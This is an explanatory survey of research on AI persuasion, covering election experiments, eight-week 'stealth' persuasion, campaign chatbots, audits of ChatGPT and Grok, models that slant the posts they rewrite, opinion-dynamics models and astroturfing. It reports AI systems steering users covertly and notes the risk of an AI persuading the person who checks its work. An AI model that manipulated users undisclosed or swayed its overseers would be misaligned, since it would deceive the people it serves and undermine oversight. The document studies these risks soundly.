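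A human-like manner may also make some of a chatbot's claims more believable. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,065 participants. Human-like chatbots strengthened belief in the stereotype among conservative women, apparently because the women found them more human and more trustworthy. This effect on one stereotype in one subgroup is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

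Evidence on longer relationships mostly concerns trust. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions, cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a computer character's efforts to build a relationship affected how much people liked it, trusted it and wanted to continue. Trust may carry over between systems. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion while they used an unfamiliar, generic chatbot for a month. Their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, and from the third week their responses to the two became more alike. Neither study tested whether this trust made people easier to persuade.

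A commentary from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy argues that people who develop feelings for an AI companion may let it shape their view of world events, which would make companions attractive to governments. Lachman (2026) warns that chatbots could draw on hundreds of past conversations about a user's health, money and relationships to find the pitch that suits the user's fears. Neither source offers data. The Levers experiments found little benefit from personalisation, but they used only short profiles. Detailed personal knowledge could also help a persuader choose when to make an offer, such as a loan to someone worried about debt.

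By contrast, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments. Those who changed their minds tended to trust AI more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also had a higher need for cognition, but the three experiments on susceptibility described earlier linked that trait to resistance, so it may not reliably predict who is at risk.

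Long contact also gives users more chances to catch a chatbot's mistakes. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude lost influence over people who had stayed confident of the right answer while it argued for a wrong one. Users can seldom check what a companion chatbot says about their marriage or politics in this way, because those questions have no answer key. To measure the effect of a long relationship, researchers could randomly give some users a chatbot that remembers them and others one that starts afresh each day, then compare how much each changes its users' opinions over several months.

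## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

Persuading people is harder in an election than in a paid chat about policy, because voters hear from both sides for months and most already know which party they prefer. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion close to that setting in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), with experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

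### Election experiments in three countries

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100 and then talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The median conversation took about six minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI system. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that participants had also explained their preferences in writing and that the researchers gave these explanations to the chatbot.

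In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that shifts among opponents reached 10 points in Canada and Poland. Americans may have moved less because they had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade. As in the Levers experiments, evidence mattered, and chatbots that had to argue without facts were far less persuasive. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones.

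These effects are large for a political campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. This compares ratings with votes, but the advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed moved a similar rating by only 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. However, that figure covers all viewers, while the 4-point effect applies only to people who began on the other side.

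David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 American respondents changed how they would vote "if the election were held that day". In Canada and Poland, about one in ten did. He added that voting intentions are not votes. Someone who changes her mind after six minutes with a chatbot can still hear from the other side before election day. The American effect also faded, with only about a third of it, little more than one point, remaining a month later.

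Because ballots are secret, researchers who wanted to measure votes directly would have to offer a chatbot to voters in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results, as Pons did with canvassing in France. But if 1% of a precinct's voters accepted the offer and one in 25 of those switched sides, the precinct's vote would change by only 0.04 percentage points, far too little to detect.

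### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Most people who use chatbots are not looking for a political debate. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, expects that steering would therefore be harder to notice in ordinary use. For example, someone who asks what to cook might be told that the suggested dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Researchers call it stealth persuasion when a system argues for a position during an ordinary exchange without disclosing its aim.

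Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One randomly chosen group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI system openly tried to change their minds.

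Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the overt conversation had an effect of 21.

The stealth figure is an average over everyone who had the modified chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy, just as Nickerson's first estimate included voters who never took the call. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the subject, its effect on the others depends on how many did:

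| Share of users who raised the subject | Implied effect on those users, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

The small effect across the whole group has two possible explanations. If every user raised the subject, stealthy arguments are very weak. If only one in ten did, the arguments worked about as well on those users as an open conversation, but most users never encountered them. If the second explanation is right, the effect should be larger on subjects that people raise more often. People may seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, but they may ask about their health or their children several times a week.

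If the three groups were about equal in size, and first and final answers correlated at 0.8 as in the opening section's example, the estimate's 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. That range includes zero, but even its top is only a quarter of the overt conversation's effect. Part of the remaining difference may come from timing, because the overt conversation took place after the weeks of ordinary use. Its effect was probably fresh when participants gave their final answers, while some of the stealthy arguments were weeks old.

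A chatbot that tries to persuade users only when they raise one particular subject is also a mild form of stealth persuasion. An operator could have the chatbot bring the subject up itself, as in Teeny's example, though users might notice and leave. The chatbot could also slant its answers on many subjects at once, and an experiment on a single policy cannot show how those effects would add up.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for the many people who would never choose such a conversation and may also resent attempts to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write that most research on AI persuasion has relied on enforced exposure and ignored whether people find such outreach legitimate.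 They report that Americans and Britons judge political outreach more negatively when it tries to persuade and when it uses AI.

Some people do look for arguments, however. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and ask others to talk them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, some from accounts with invented life stories. They reported that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators objected, and the researchers decided not to publish the work. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since analysed the persuasive tactics the AI used. The researchers had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. But the people who changed their minds were not paid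 to read the comments and did not know they were in a study.

### How long the effects last

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recontacted its persuadees in September 2026. For the experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation, in points | Effect five to ten months later (95% interval) |
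|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, the AI systems were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4), whose effect was no longer detectable. The AI systems kept 14% of their original effect and the humans 5%, but the human estimate is so uncertain that the humans could have kept as much as a quarter. The follow-up therefore does not show that opinions changed by AI systems last longer than opinions changed by humans. The researchers had not registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to AI systems were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans.

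The small effect that remained after ten months is some evidence against an old worry about persuasion experiments, that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Few people would keep doing that for so long. The researchers also considered whether the AI succeeded because its long, fast messages left people too little time to think of objections. Opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, but the researchers saw no sign that it did.

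In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again asked how much they would give to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. This matters less for a charity than for a political party, because the charity already has the money from the first conversation, while the party needs people to stay persuaded until they vote.

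Other AI experiments suggest that effects fade at different speeds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, opinions on college tuition had mostly moved back after five weeks, whereas in Costello and colleagues' experiment, reductions in conspiracy belief lasted at least two months. This is possibly because people seldom see new evidence for an old conspiracy theory but hear new arguments about taxes and immigration in the news every day.

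A campaign could respond by waiting until shortly before the vote, so that the effect of a conversation has less time to fade. But Kalla and Broockman found that voters are hardest to persuade close to a general election. The campaign could also talk to the same voters several times. Nobody knows whether a second and third conversation would add to the effect of the first or only restore what had faded.

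### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

For the American congressional elections of November 2026, some campaigns hired companies whose chatbots text voters and converse with anyone who answers. The chatbot from one of these companies, Convos.ai, discusses only the speeches, press releases and website that the campaign supplies. The system then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer). The campaign can read every conversation, and most states do not require it to tell voters that they are texting with an AI system.

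Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News before the election that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. That is a reply rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. These rates are close to the response rate of just under 1% that Chen and colleagues got on Meta's platforms.

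Vector's Marty Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, compared with the 14 minutes typical of the contest with experts. In one exchange he watched, a woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never shared this with anyone. But Santalucia sells the service, and long conversations do not show that anyone changed their vote.

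As a rough estimate, if one voter in 25 switched sides, as in the American experiment, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have produced 1,400 switches, or one for every 2,100 texts. If a third of those lasted a month, about 470 would remain, spread over all the races the firm worked on. Under the same assumptions, Parsi would have had 16 switches at first and about five a month later. The true numbers could be lower, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support that campaign, or higher, if an hour of conversation persuades more people than six minutes does.

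### Ordinary chatbots during the campaign

Far more voters use general chatbots than answer campaign texts. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) gives preliminary results from an audit by Princeton researchers of what ChatGPT told some of these voters. The audit covered 160 participants before the election and 167 about a week after it, in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the slant of each answer from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans.

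With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it. The second figure could be due to chance. This slant would tend to confirm what people already think rather than change their minds. Answers to a set of news questions leaned nearly one point towards the Democrats on average, both before and after the election, though the judges may have been biased themselves.

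ChatGPT rarely told people how to vote. Before the election, it recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions such as whom to support if you care most about the cost of living. After the election, when the researchers asked whom they should have voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those answers named a Democrat, and memory made no difference to how often ChatGPT recommended a candidate. The increase may have come from safeguards that applied only until the vote, or from the past tense of the question.

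The audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on readers, but it also gives some evidence of how often users discuss politics with ChatGPT. Participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them. According to its answers, 41% had discussed politics, elections or government with it at some point before the election, and 50% after. So perhaps half of these users had conversations in which stealth persuasion on some political subject was possible. The share who had discussed any particular policy must have been lower.

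### AI-made advertisements and foreign operations

Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the*. The Wesleyan Media Project counted close to 300 of them, most with Republican sponsors. One appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another appeared to show Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both men won. Many of the advertisements altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative.

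These videos are a poor test of the kind of AI persuasion the experiments measured. The AI supplied pictures for an old kind of message, a short film attacking an opponent, and could not respond to a viewer's doubts. The videos lacked nearly everything that gave AI systems an advantage over human experts, such as the number of relevant facts the systems could offer in reply.

Foreign operations also used AI, and most had trouble finding an audience. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French elections at once, and over 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts. Another campaign, linked to Iran, published about 100 articles under false names, but most were about relations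 between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, said that most small operations fail at the first step, reaching people, though they can have more effect if influencers or politicians share their material.

### Interpreting an election without visible effects

The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and observers saw no sign that AI had changed the outcome. If AI had shifted a few races by a point, observers probably would not have noticed, because polls are often off by several points. Nobody knows what Talarico's margin would have been without the Bible video, so his victory does not show that the video failed. It might have lost him votes without changing the result, or won him votes from people who disliked it.

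Campaigns on both sides used AI, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. Some covert operations may not have become public, and people who know they were targeted have little reason to publicise it. AI companies and Meta had set up teams to watch for election abuse, so a calm election might mean that AI persuasion is weak or that the safeguards worked. Saifuddin said it was too early to tell.

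An election with no visible effect from AI persuasion is still evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If chatbots could move most of their targets by 20 points, the results would have differed widely from the polls. But a one-point effect would have produced almost the same result as no effect, so the election should hardly change anyone's view of which is closer to the truth. Campaigns could find out more by withholding texts from a random tenth of their lists and surveying everyone afterwards.

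### Exposure and persuasiveness

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) takes a more sceptical view of the lack of visible effects. He argues that if technology that out-persuades human experts is available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its results should be showing up in the world, and he finds no evidence of them. He sees this as a rare chance to check AI test results on hard-to-measure tasks against real events, which gives a hint about whether good scores in other such areas, including AI research, will carry over to the real world.

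Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand similarly calls getting people to engage with a chatbot a high bar. The limit applies to good causes too, since a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories helps only those who agree to discuss them.

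The researchers who ran the expert contest give another reason to think that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. Across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each viewer. Their AI systems were about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. Vector could have matched that advantage by raising its reply rate from 1.2% to 1.8%. The audience for an online post can vary from ten people to ten million.

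This argument applies more to campaigns that have to find an audience than to the companies that run popular chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, some of them about politics. Knowing that they are talking to an AI system does not seem to protect people much, since participants in the *Nature* experiments knew and still changed their minds. Kalla's stealth experiment is the best evidence so far on what such a company could do, and the 1-point effect it found would amount to a million people among 100 million users.

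That figure is too high, however. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, whereas a company promoting one side could convert only users who didn't already agree with it. In an evenly split public, a 1-point effect on opponents moves the total by half a point, or 500,000 people. The true effect may also be zero. A company that tried this would have to keep its instructions secret from its own staff, outside auditors and every user who compared answers with a friend.

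Tadepalli's inference also assumes that campaigns have had time to learn how to use the technology. Katie Harbath, who advises campaigns and once worked at Facebook, told CBS News before the midterms that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". If campaigns use chatbots widely for several years and their own randomised tests keep finding no persuasive effect, inexperience will no longer explain that result.

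Elections and the exposure argument provide little evidence about persuasion aimed at a few people, such as lobbying a minister or defrauding a handful of victims. The researchers in the expert contest raise the case of an AI system that persuades the person who checks its work. That person has to read what the system writes, so the system already has the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

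## How unequal persuasion changes collective belief

A chatbot that talks to millions of people can give them all the same error, and these errors add up when people vote or discuss what they believe. If each user had a different small error, most of the errors would cancel out. Experiments on individuals measure the size of each error, but the effect on a society also depends on how far people's errors are in the same direction.

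### Many voters with one adviser

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose a town votes on whether its old bridge is safe. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, meaning one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A majority vote is then right about 75% of the time with 11 voters, about 98% with 101, and almost always with 1,001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

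A classic extension of the theorem gives the voters an "opinion leader". Each voter copies the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Suppose the leader is a chatbot and 30% of the voters copy it. When the chatbot is right, the share of correct votes is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

When the chatbot is wrong, the share of correct votes falls to 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. In a large town, the majority is therefore wrong whenever the chatbot is, even though 70% of the voters ignored it.

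If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, each voter who copies it acts sensibly. The average voter's chance of being right rises from 60% to just over 70%. But the town's chance of being right falls from near certainty to 95%, and a study that measured only individuals would miss that drop.

When voters are right 60% of the time, only about 17% of them need to copy a leader for the majority to start being wrong when the leader is wrong. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translated copying into correlation. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the probability of copying. At 17%, that is about 0.03, so two neighbours' votes would look almost unrelated even though the town's majority could no longer correct the leader's mistakes.

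Real voters were never independent, because they share witness reports, concepts and ways of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a large group "cannot beat the facts". If the only engineering report on the bridge is misleading, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more certain. It is therefore fairer to compare one shared source with several. Suppose the 30% who copy divide evenly among five newspapers, each right 95% of the time and making mistakes independently. In a large town, the majority is then wrong only if at least four of the five papers are wrong. That happens about once in 33,000 questions, compared with once in 20 for the single chatbot.

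Users could get some of this protection by consulting several chatbots, if the chatbots make different mistakes. Someone who asks three systems, each right 90% of the time, and gets the same answer from all three can be 99.9% sure of it if their errors are independent. If the three always make the same mistakes, she can be only 90% sure, and she can't tell from the answers which case she is in. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that AI systems are rarely independent, because they share training data or descend from the same models. They also cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent.

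Too much agreement among advisers can be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculated that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. If a panel of that size rarely splits, either the questions are easy or its members are making the same mistakes.

### A small slant repeated every week

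A shared source can also move a group gradually. Sociologists study this with models in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100, and each week everyone forms a new opinion that is 98% the average of their own and their friends' opinions and 2% the opinion of one fixed source, such as a chatbot whose answers always lean the same way. If nobody's friends count for more than anyone else's, the gap between the group's average and the source shrinks by 2% a week. The share of the gap that the group covers in a year is

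1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 65%

A town that starts at 50, with a source at 80, reaches about 69 or 70 after a year. Eventually it gets to 80.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990, adds one assumption: people keep returning to the opinion they started with. Suppose this starting opinion gets a weight of 0.10 each week, the source still gets 0.02, and friends get the remaining 0.88. The group stops moving when the pull of the source balances the pull of the past, after covering

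0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6

of the distance. The town stops at 55. It makes nine-tenths of that move in about four months, and then stays where it is however long the source keeps going.

The two models' results differ so much because they treat people's starting opinions differently. In the first, each week's averaging dilutes the starting opinions until nothing is left of them, so even a source with a tiny weight eventually brings everyone to its view. In the second, people give their starting opinion the same weight every week, so the result depends on how that weight compares with the source's, which is 0.02 throughout the table.

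| Weekly weight on starting opinion | Distance covered after a year | Distance covered in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 17% |

Nobody has measured these weights for chatbots and politics. Persuasion fades in experiments, which suggests that people return towards their old views. But they can only return to a view they already had, so the first row of the table may be more accurate for a question that is new to everyone, or for a child who grows up asking a chatbot about everything.

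A small slant builds up only when other influences do not offset it. For example, if a second source at 20 has the same weight as the one at 80, the town stays at 50 in both models.

### Models that rewrite people's posts

Social media platforms have offered tools that polish a user's post or explain someone else's, so a model can influence a conversation between two people who never asked for its opinion. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. The models had to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

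Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts whose position was known. The researchers mainly measured the difference between the original's score and the rewrite's. They left out rewrites that changed sides, because a user would probably refuse to publish them.

In the main test, which used posts from Twitter, Google's Gemma 3 produced a consistent slant on every topic. For example, it made most posts about feminism more favourable. The University of Oxford's statement about the research, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), reports that models favoured gun control and marijuana legalisation and pushed against atheism and the death penalty. Models from five families had largely similar slants, possibly because they learned from much the same text. A user who switched models would often have received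 the same push, and this kind of shared error makes a second adviser less useful.

In the main test, Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism, so the slant was not purely political. Some of the effect may come from a tendency to make posts sound more enthusiastic.

A model's stated opinion was also a poor predictor of how it would edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinions models stated and the slants they introduced was 0.41. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to make people's posts about it less favourable. Software produced all these scores, and the researchers did not test whether human readers noticed the changes. LinkedIn had offered a similar tool for more than two years and withdrew it shortly after the researchers submitted their paper.

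### One instruction on X

The researchers also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses Grok to add context to posts. They recreated it from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok produced 1,170 claims, which another language model sorted by stance.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same post, Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38).

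That imbalance alone does not prove unfairness, because the pro-life posts in the sample might have made claims that were easier to support. To avoid this problem, Tsirtsis and colleagues next compared explanations of the same posts, removing each of X's four guidelines in turn. One guideline told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary, and including it increased the imbalance by 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, the imbalance was not statistically significant. A general instruction to be sceptical therefore appears to have produced most of the slant on abortion. The posts dated from 2016, though, and nobody has shown that the same instruction slants explanations on other subjects.

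### Simulated networks

Those measurements describe what models write. To estimate the effect on public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used simulations. They took a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links, assigned the users invented opinions, and updated those opinions using the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In many runs, they assumed that 60% of the users passed every post through Gemma, and they estimated the resulting shifts from the earlier measurements.

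The average opinion moved in the direction of Gemma's slant, most strongly when users were not stubborn and began almost evenly divided. At most, it moved 8.9 times as far as a single round of rewriting would have. That ratio is large because one round does very little. In the town that stops at 55, the source moves the average by 2% of the distance in the first week and by a sixth in the end, which is already an amplification of about 8.3.

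For a simpler network, in which everyone is equally stubborn and influence balances out, the researchers derived the amplification exactly:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion, and m is the fraction of a post's distance from the position that the AI treats as neutral that remains after rewriting. If m is 0.95, the amplification is 6.2 when λ is 0.1 and 2.1 when λ is 0.3. When λ is 0.5, the amplification is 0.95, so the network slightly weakens the slant.

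The simulations also assumed that users of the tool accepted every edit and that readers took the edited posts at face value. In practice, a writer may reject an edit that overstates her view, and readers may discount posts that sound machine-made. A platform could measure the real effect by giving the tool to randomly chosen groups of friends and surveying everyone months later.

Other simulations use language models to play the people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated agents with starting beliefs drawn from the ChangeMyView forum repeatedly consulted an authority that could see what they all believed. The agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held similar views. Unlike the town's fixed source, this authority learns from the people it advises. When it repeats a popular belief back to them, they may mistake their own opinion for independent confirmation from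 an expert. Real chatbots also learn from what people write, but the simulation is far simpler than the way people form beliefs or developers train models.

The outcome of a simulation can also depend on the choice of model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) reports simulations that began with opinions equally divided. Llama agents mostly drifted from the extremes towards agreement, while Gemma agents stayed split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. People may follow neither pattern. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three peer comments on each of three subjects, such as universal basic income, and on average moved slightly towards more balanced positions.

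AI mediation could also bring people together. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that such mediation can weaken people's tendency to associate only with those who share their opinions. It cites an earlier experiment in which AI-suggested replies increased people's trust in their conversation partners. A tool that reduces hostility can still slant what people say, so a platform would need to measure both hostility and slant.

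### Crowding out other voices

A persuader can also affect a public debate by producing many messages. People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they often misjudge the number. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that AI could worsen this misjudgment through astroturfing, or faking popular support by posting in the names of many apparently ordinary people. Governments have paid people to do this, and an AI system could do it much more cheaply.

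Suppose a council asks residents whether to close the high street to cars and gets 200 letters, 120 of them in favour. Its staff have time to read 100, chosen at random, so they would expect about 60 in favour. An opponent then sends 1,000 AI-written letters against the plan under invented names. Now only about 10 of the 100 letters the staff read will be in favour.

Even fake letters that reflected public opinion perfectly would do harm. If 600 of the 1,000 were in favour, the staff would judge the balance of opinion correctly, but only about 17 of the letters they read would come from real residents. A wheelchair user's letter about kerb heights would probably go unread.

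Even before modern chatbots existed, fake comments made up most of the responses to two American public consultations. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. A college student had generated 7.7 million of them on one side, and a campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million on the other. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a federal consultation on health coverage in Idaho. They made up just over half of the total, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the officials and withdrew them.

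Public consultations are especially exposed to mass submissions because officials are supposed to consider every submission. Social media platforms, by contrast, choose what to show, so an operator who posts more does not necessarily reach more people. For example, most of the foreign influence operations around the 2026 US midterms had trouble finding an audience. Fake accounts could still mislead people about what their neighbours think, but there is little evidence that AI-run accounts have done so on a large scale.

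*Artificial Influence* raises a different concern about scale, that a system able to persuade millions of people directly could change mass opinion very quickly. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people were more careful about what they would post than about what they privately believed. That caution slows a rumour, which normally has to pass from person to person, but it would not slow a chatbot that told every user the same thing in private.

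### Distrust as a defence

People who know that a system can argue well for any conclusion may decide to ignore its arguments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this defence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), arguing that it is often wise to refuse to believe a valid argument. He had read books of crank ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, an argument's persuasiveness was almost no evidence that it was right.

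The name comes from experiments in which animals that could not escape electric shocks eventually stopped trying. Bayes' rule shows why giving up can be reasonable for a listener:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing case if true / chance of a convincing case if false)

Suppose advocates can find a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. True claims are then four times as likely as false ones to have a convincing case, so hearing one should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. If better persuaders can find a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio falls to 1.06, and her confidence should rise only to 51%. She would be right to respond less, but honest advocates would lose nearly all their ability to inform her, even though their arguments were as sound as before.

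The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that listeners are already partly in this position, since models were about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. But the debunking worked only because people were willing to consider an argument. Someone who has stopped listening keeps whatever false beliefs she already has. Parents who have learned to ignore frightening stories about vaccines may also ignore a well-founded warning about one.

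Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, and distrusted arguments only in fields that he knew little about and that were notorious for misleading ones. People who cannot tell which fields those are will find this hard to copy. People who stop trusting arguments altogether have to judge claims some other way, often by whether the speaker belongs to a familiar group. If two groups each trust only their own members, neither can correct the other, however good its evidence.

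General distrust can also help people escape blame. The political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and two colleagues ran experiments in which Americans learned of real scandals involving politicians. When a politician falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation, the politician regained some support. The excuse did not work against video, but these experiments took place before convincing AI-made video became common.

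### Kokotajlo's argument and earlier media panics

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), written before the current generation of chatbots, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the effects of AI persuasion could add up to a general decline in collective reasoning. He expected AI to improve persuasion faster than people improved their defences. Systems could learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had to guess what had worked. Small gains in persuasiveness would matter because they compound as people share ideas. A message that gets 10% more copies than its rival in each round of sharing has about 6.7 times as many after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰).

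Kokotajlo thought movements would use these tools to keep their own members as well as to win over outsiders. Since some would have better tools than others, he expected a few large ideologies to displace many small ones. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might have overemphasized the number. Either way, society would become worse at noticing and solving its problems, and more prone to conflict. He labelled the essay speculation and expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

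As the essay predicted, conversational systems became strong persuaders, and training on past conversations made at least some models more persuasive. The essay also predicted that detailed data about people would be very valuable, but personalisation has so far added little. The 10% advantage in copying is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because an idea runs out of new people to reach and its rivals can improve.

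A common reply is that people have made similar claims about every new medium and were usually wrong. In 1938, newspapers reported that Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion had caused mass panic across America. But a ratings survey that night found that only about 2% of the households it reached were listening. Kokotajlo himself mentions claims that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century, but such claims are hard to test.

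Maja Adena and colleagues compared parts of Germany with good and poor radio reception, and found that radio's effect on votes and beliefs depended on who controlled the broadcasts and what listeners already thought. Before 1933, when broadcasts leaned against the Nazis, radio reduced the party's vote. After Hitler took power and controlled the broadcasts, radio increased it. Antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little.

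Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust predictions based only on how powerful a technology looks. They are a weaker reply to the recent work on AI, which rests partly on randomised experiments and concerns systems that, unlike radio, can answer a listener's objections. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, a reader proposed that a new medium is controlled by a few people at first and becomes more truthful as others start to use it. Kokotajlo thought that science and business did tend towards the truth in this way, but doubted that politics and religion did. An investor who is wrong about a company loses money, whereas a voter who is wrong about a tax may never find out, and her mistake has almost no effect on her unless many others make it too.

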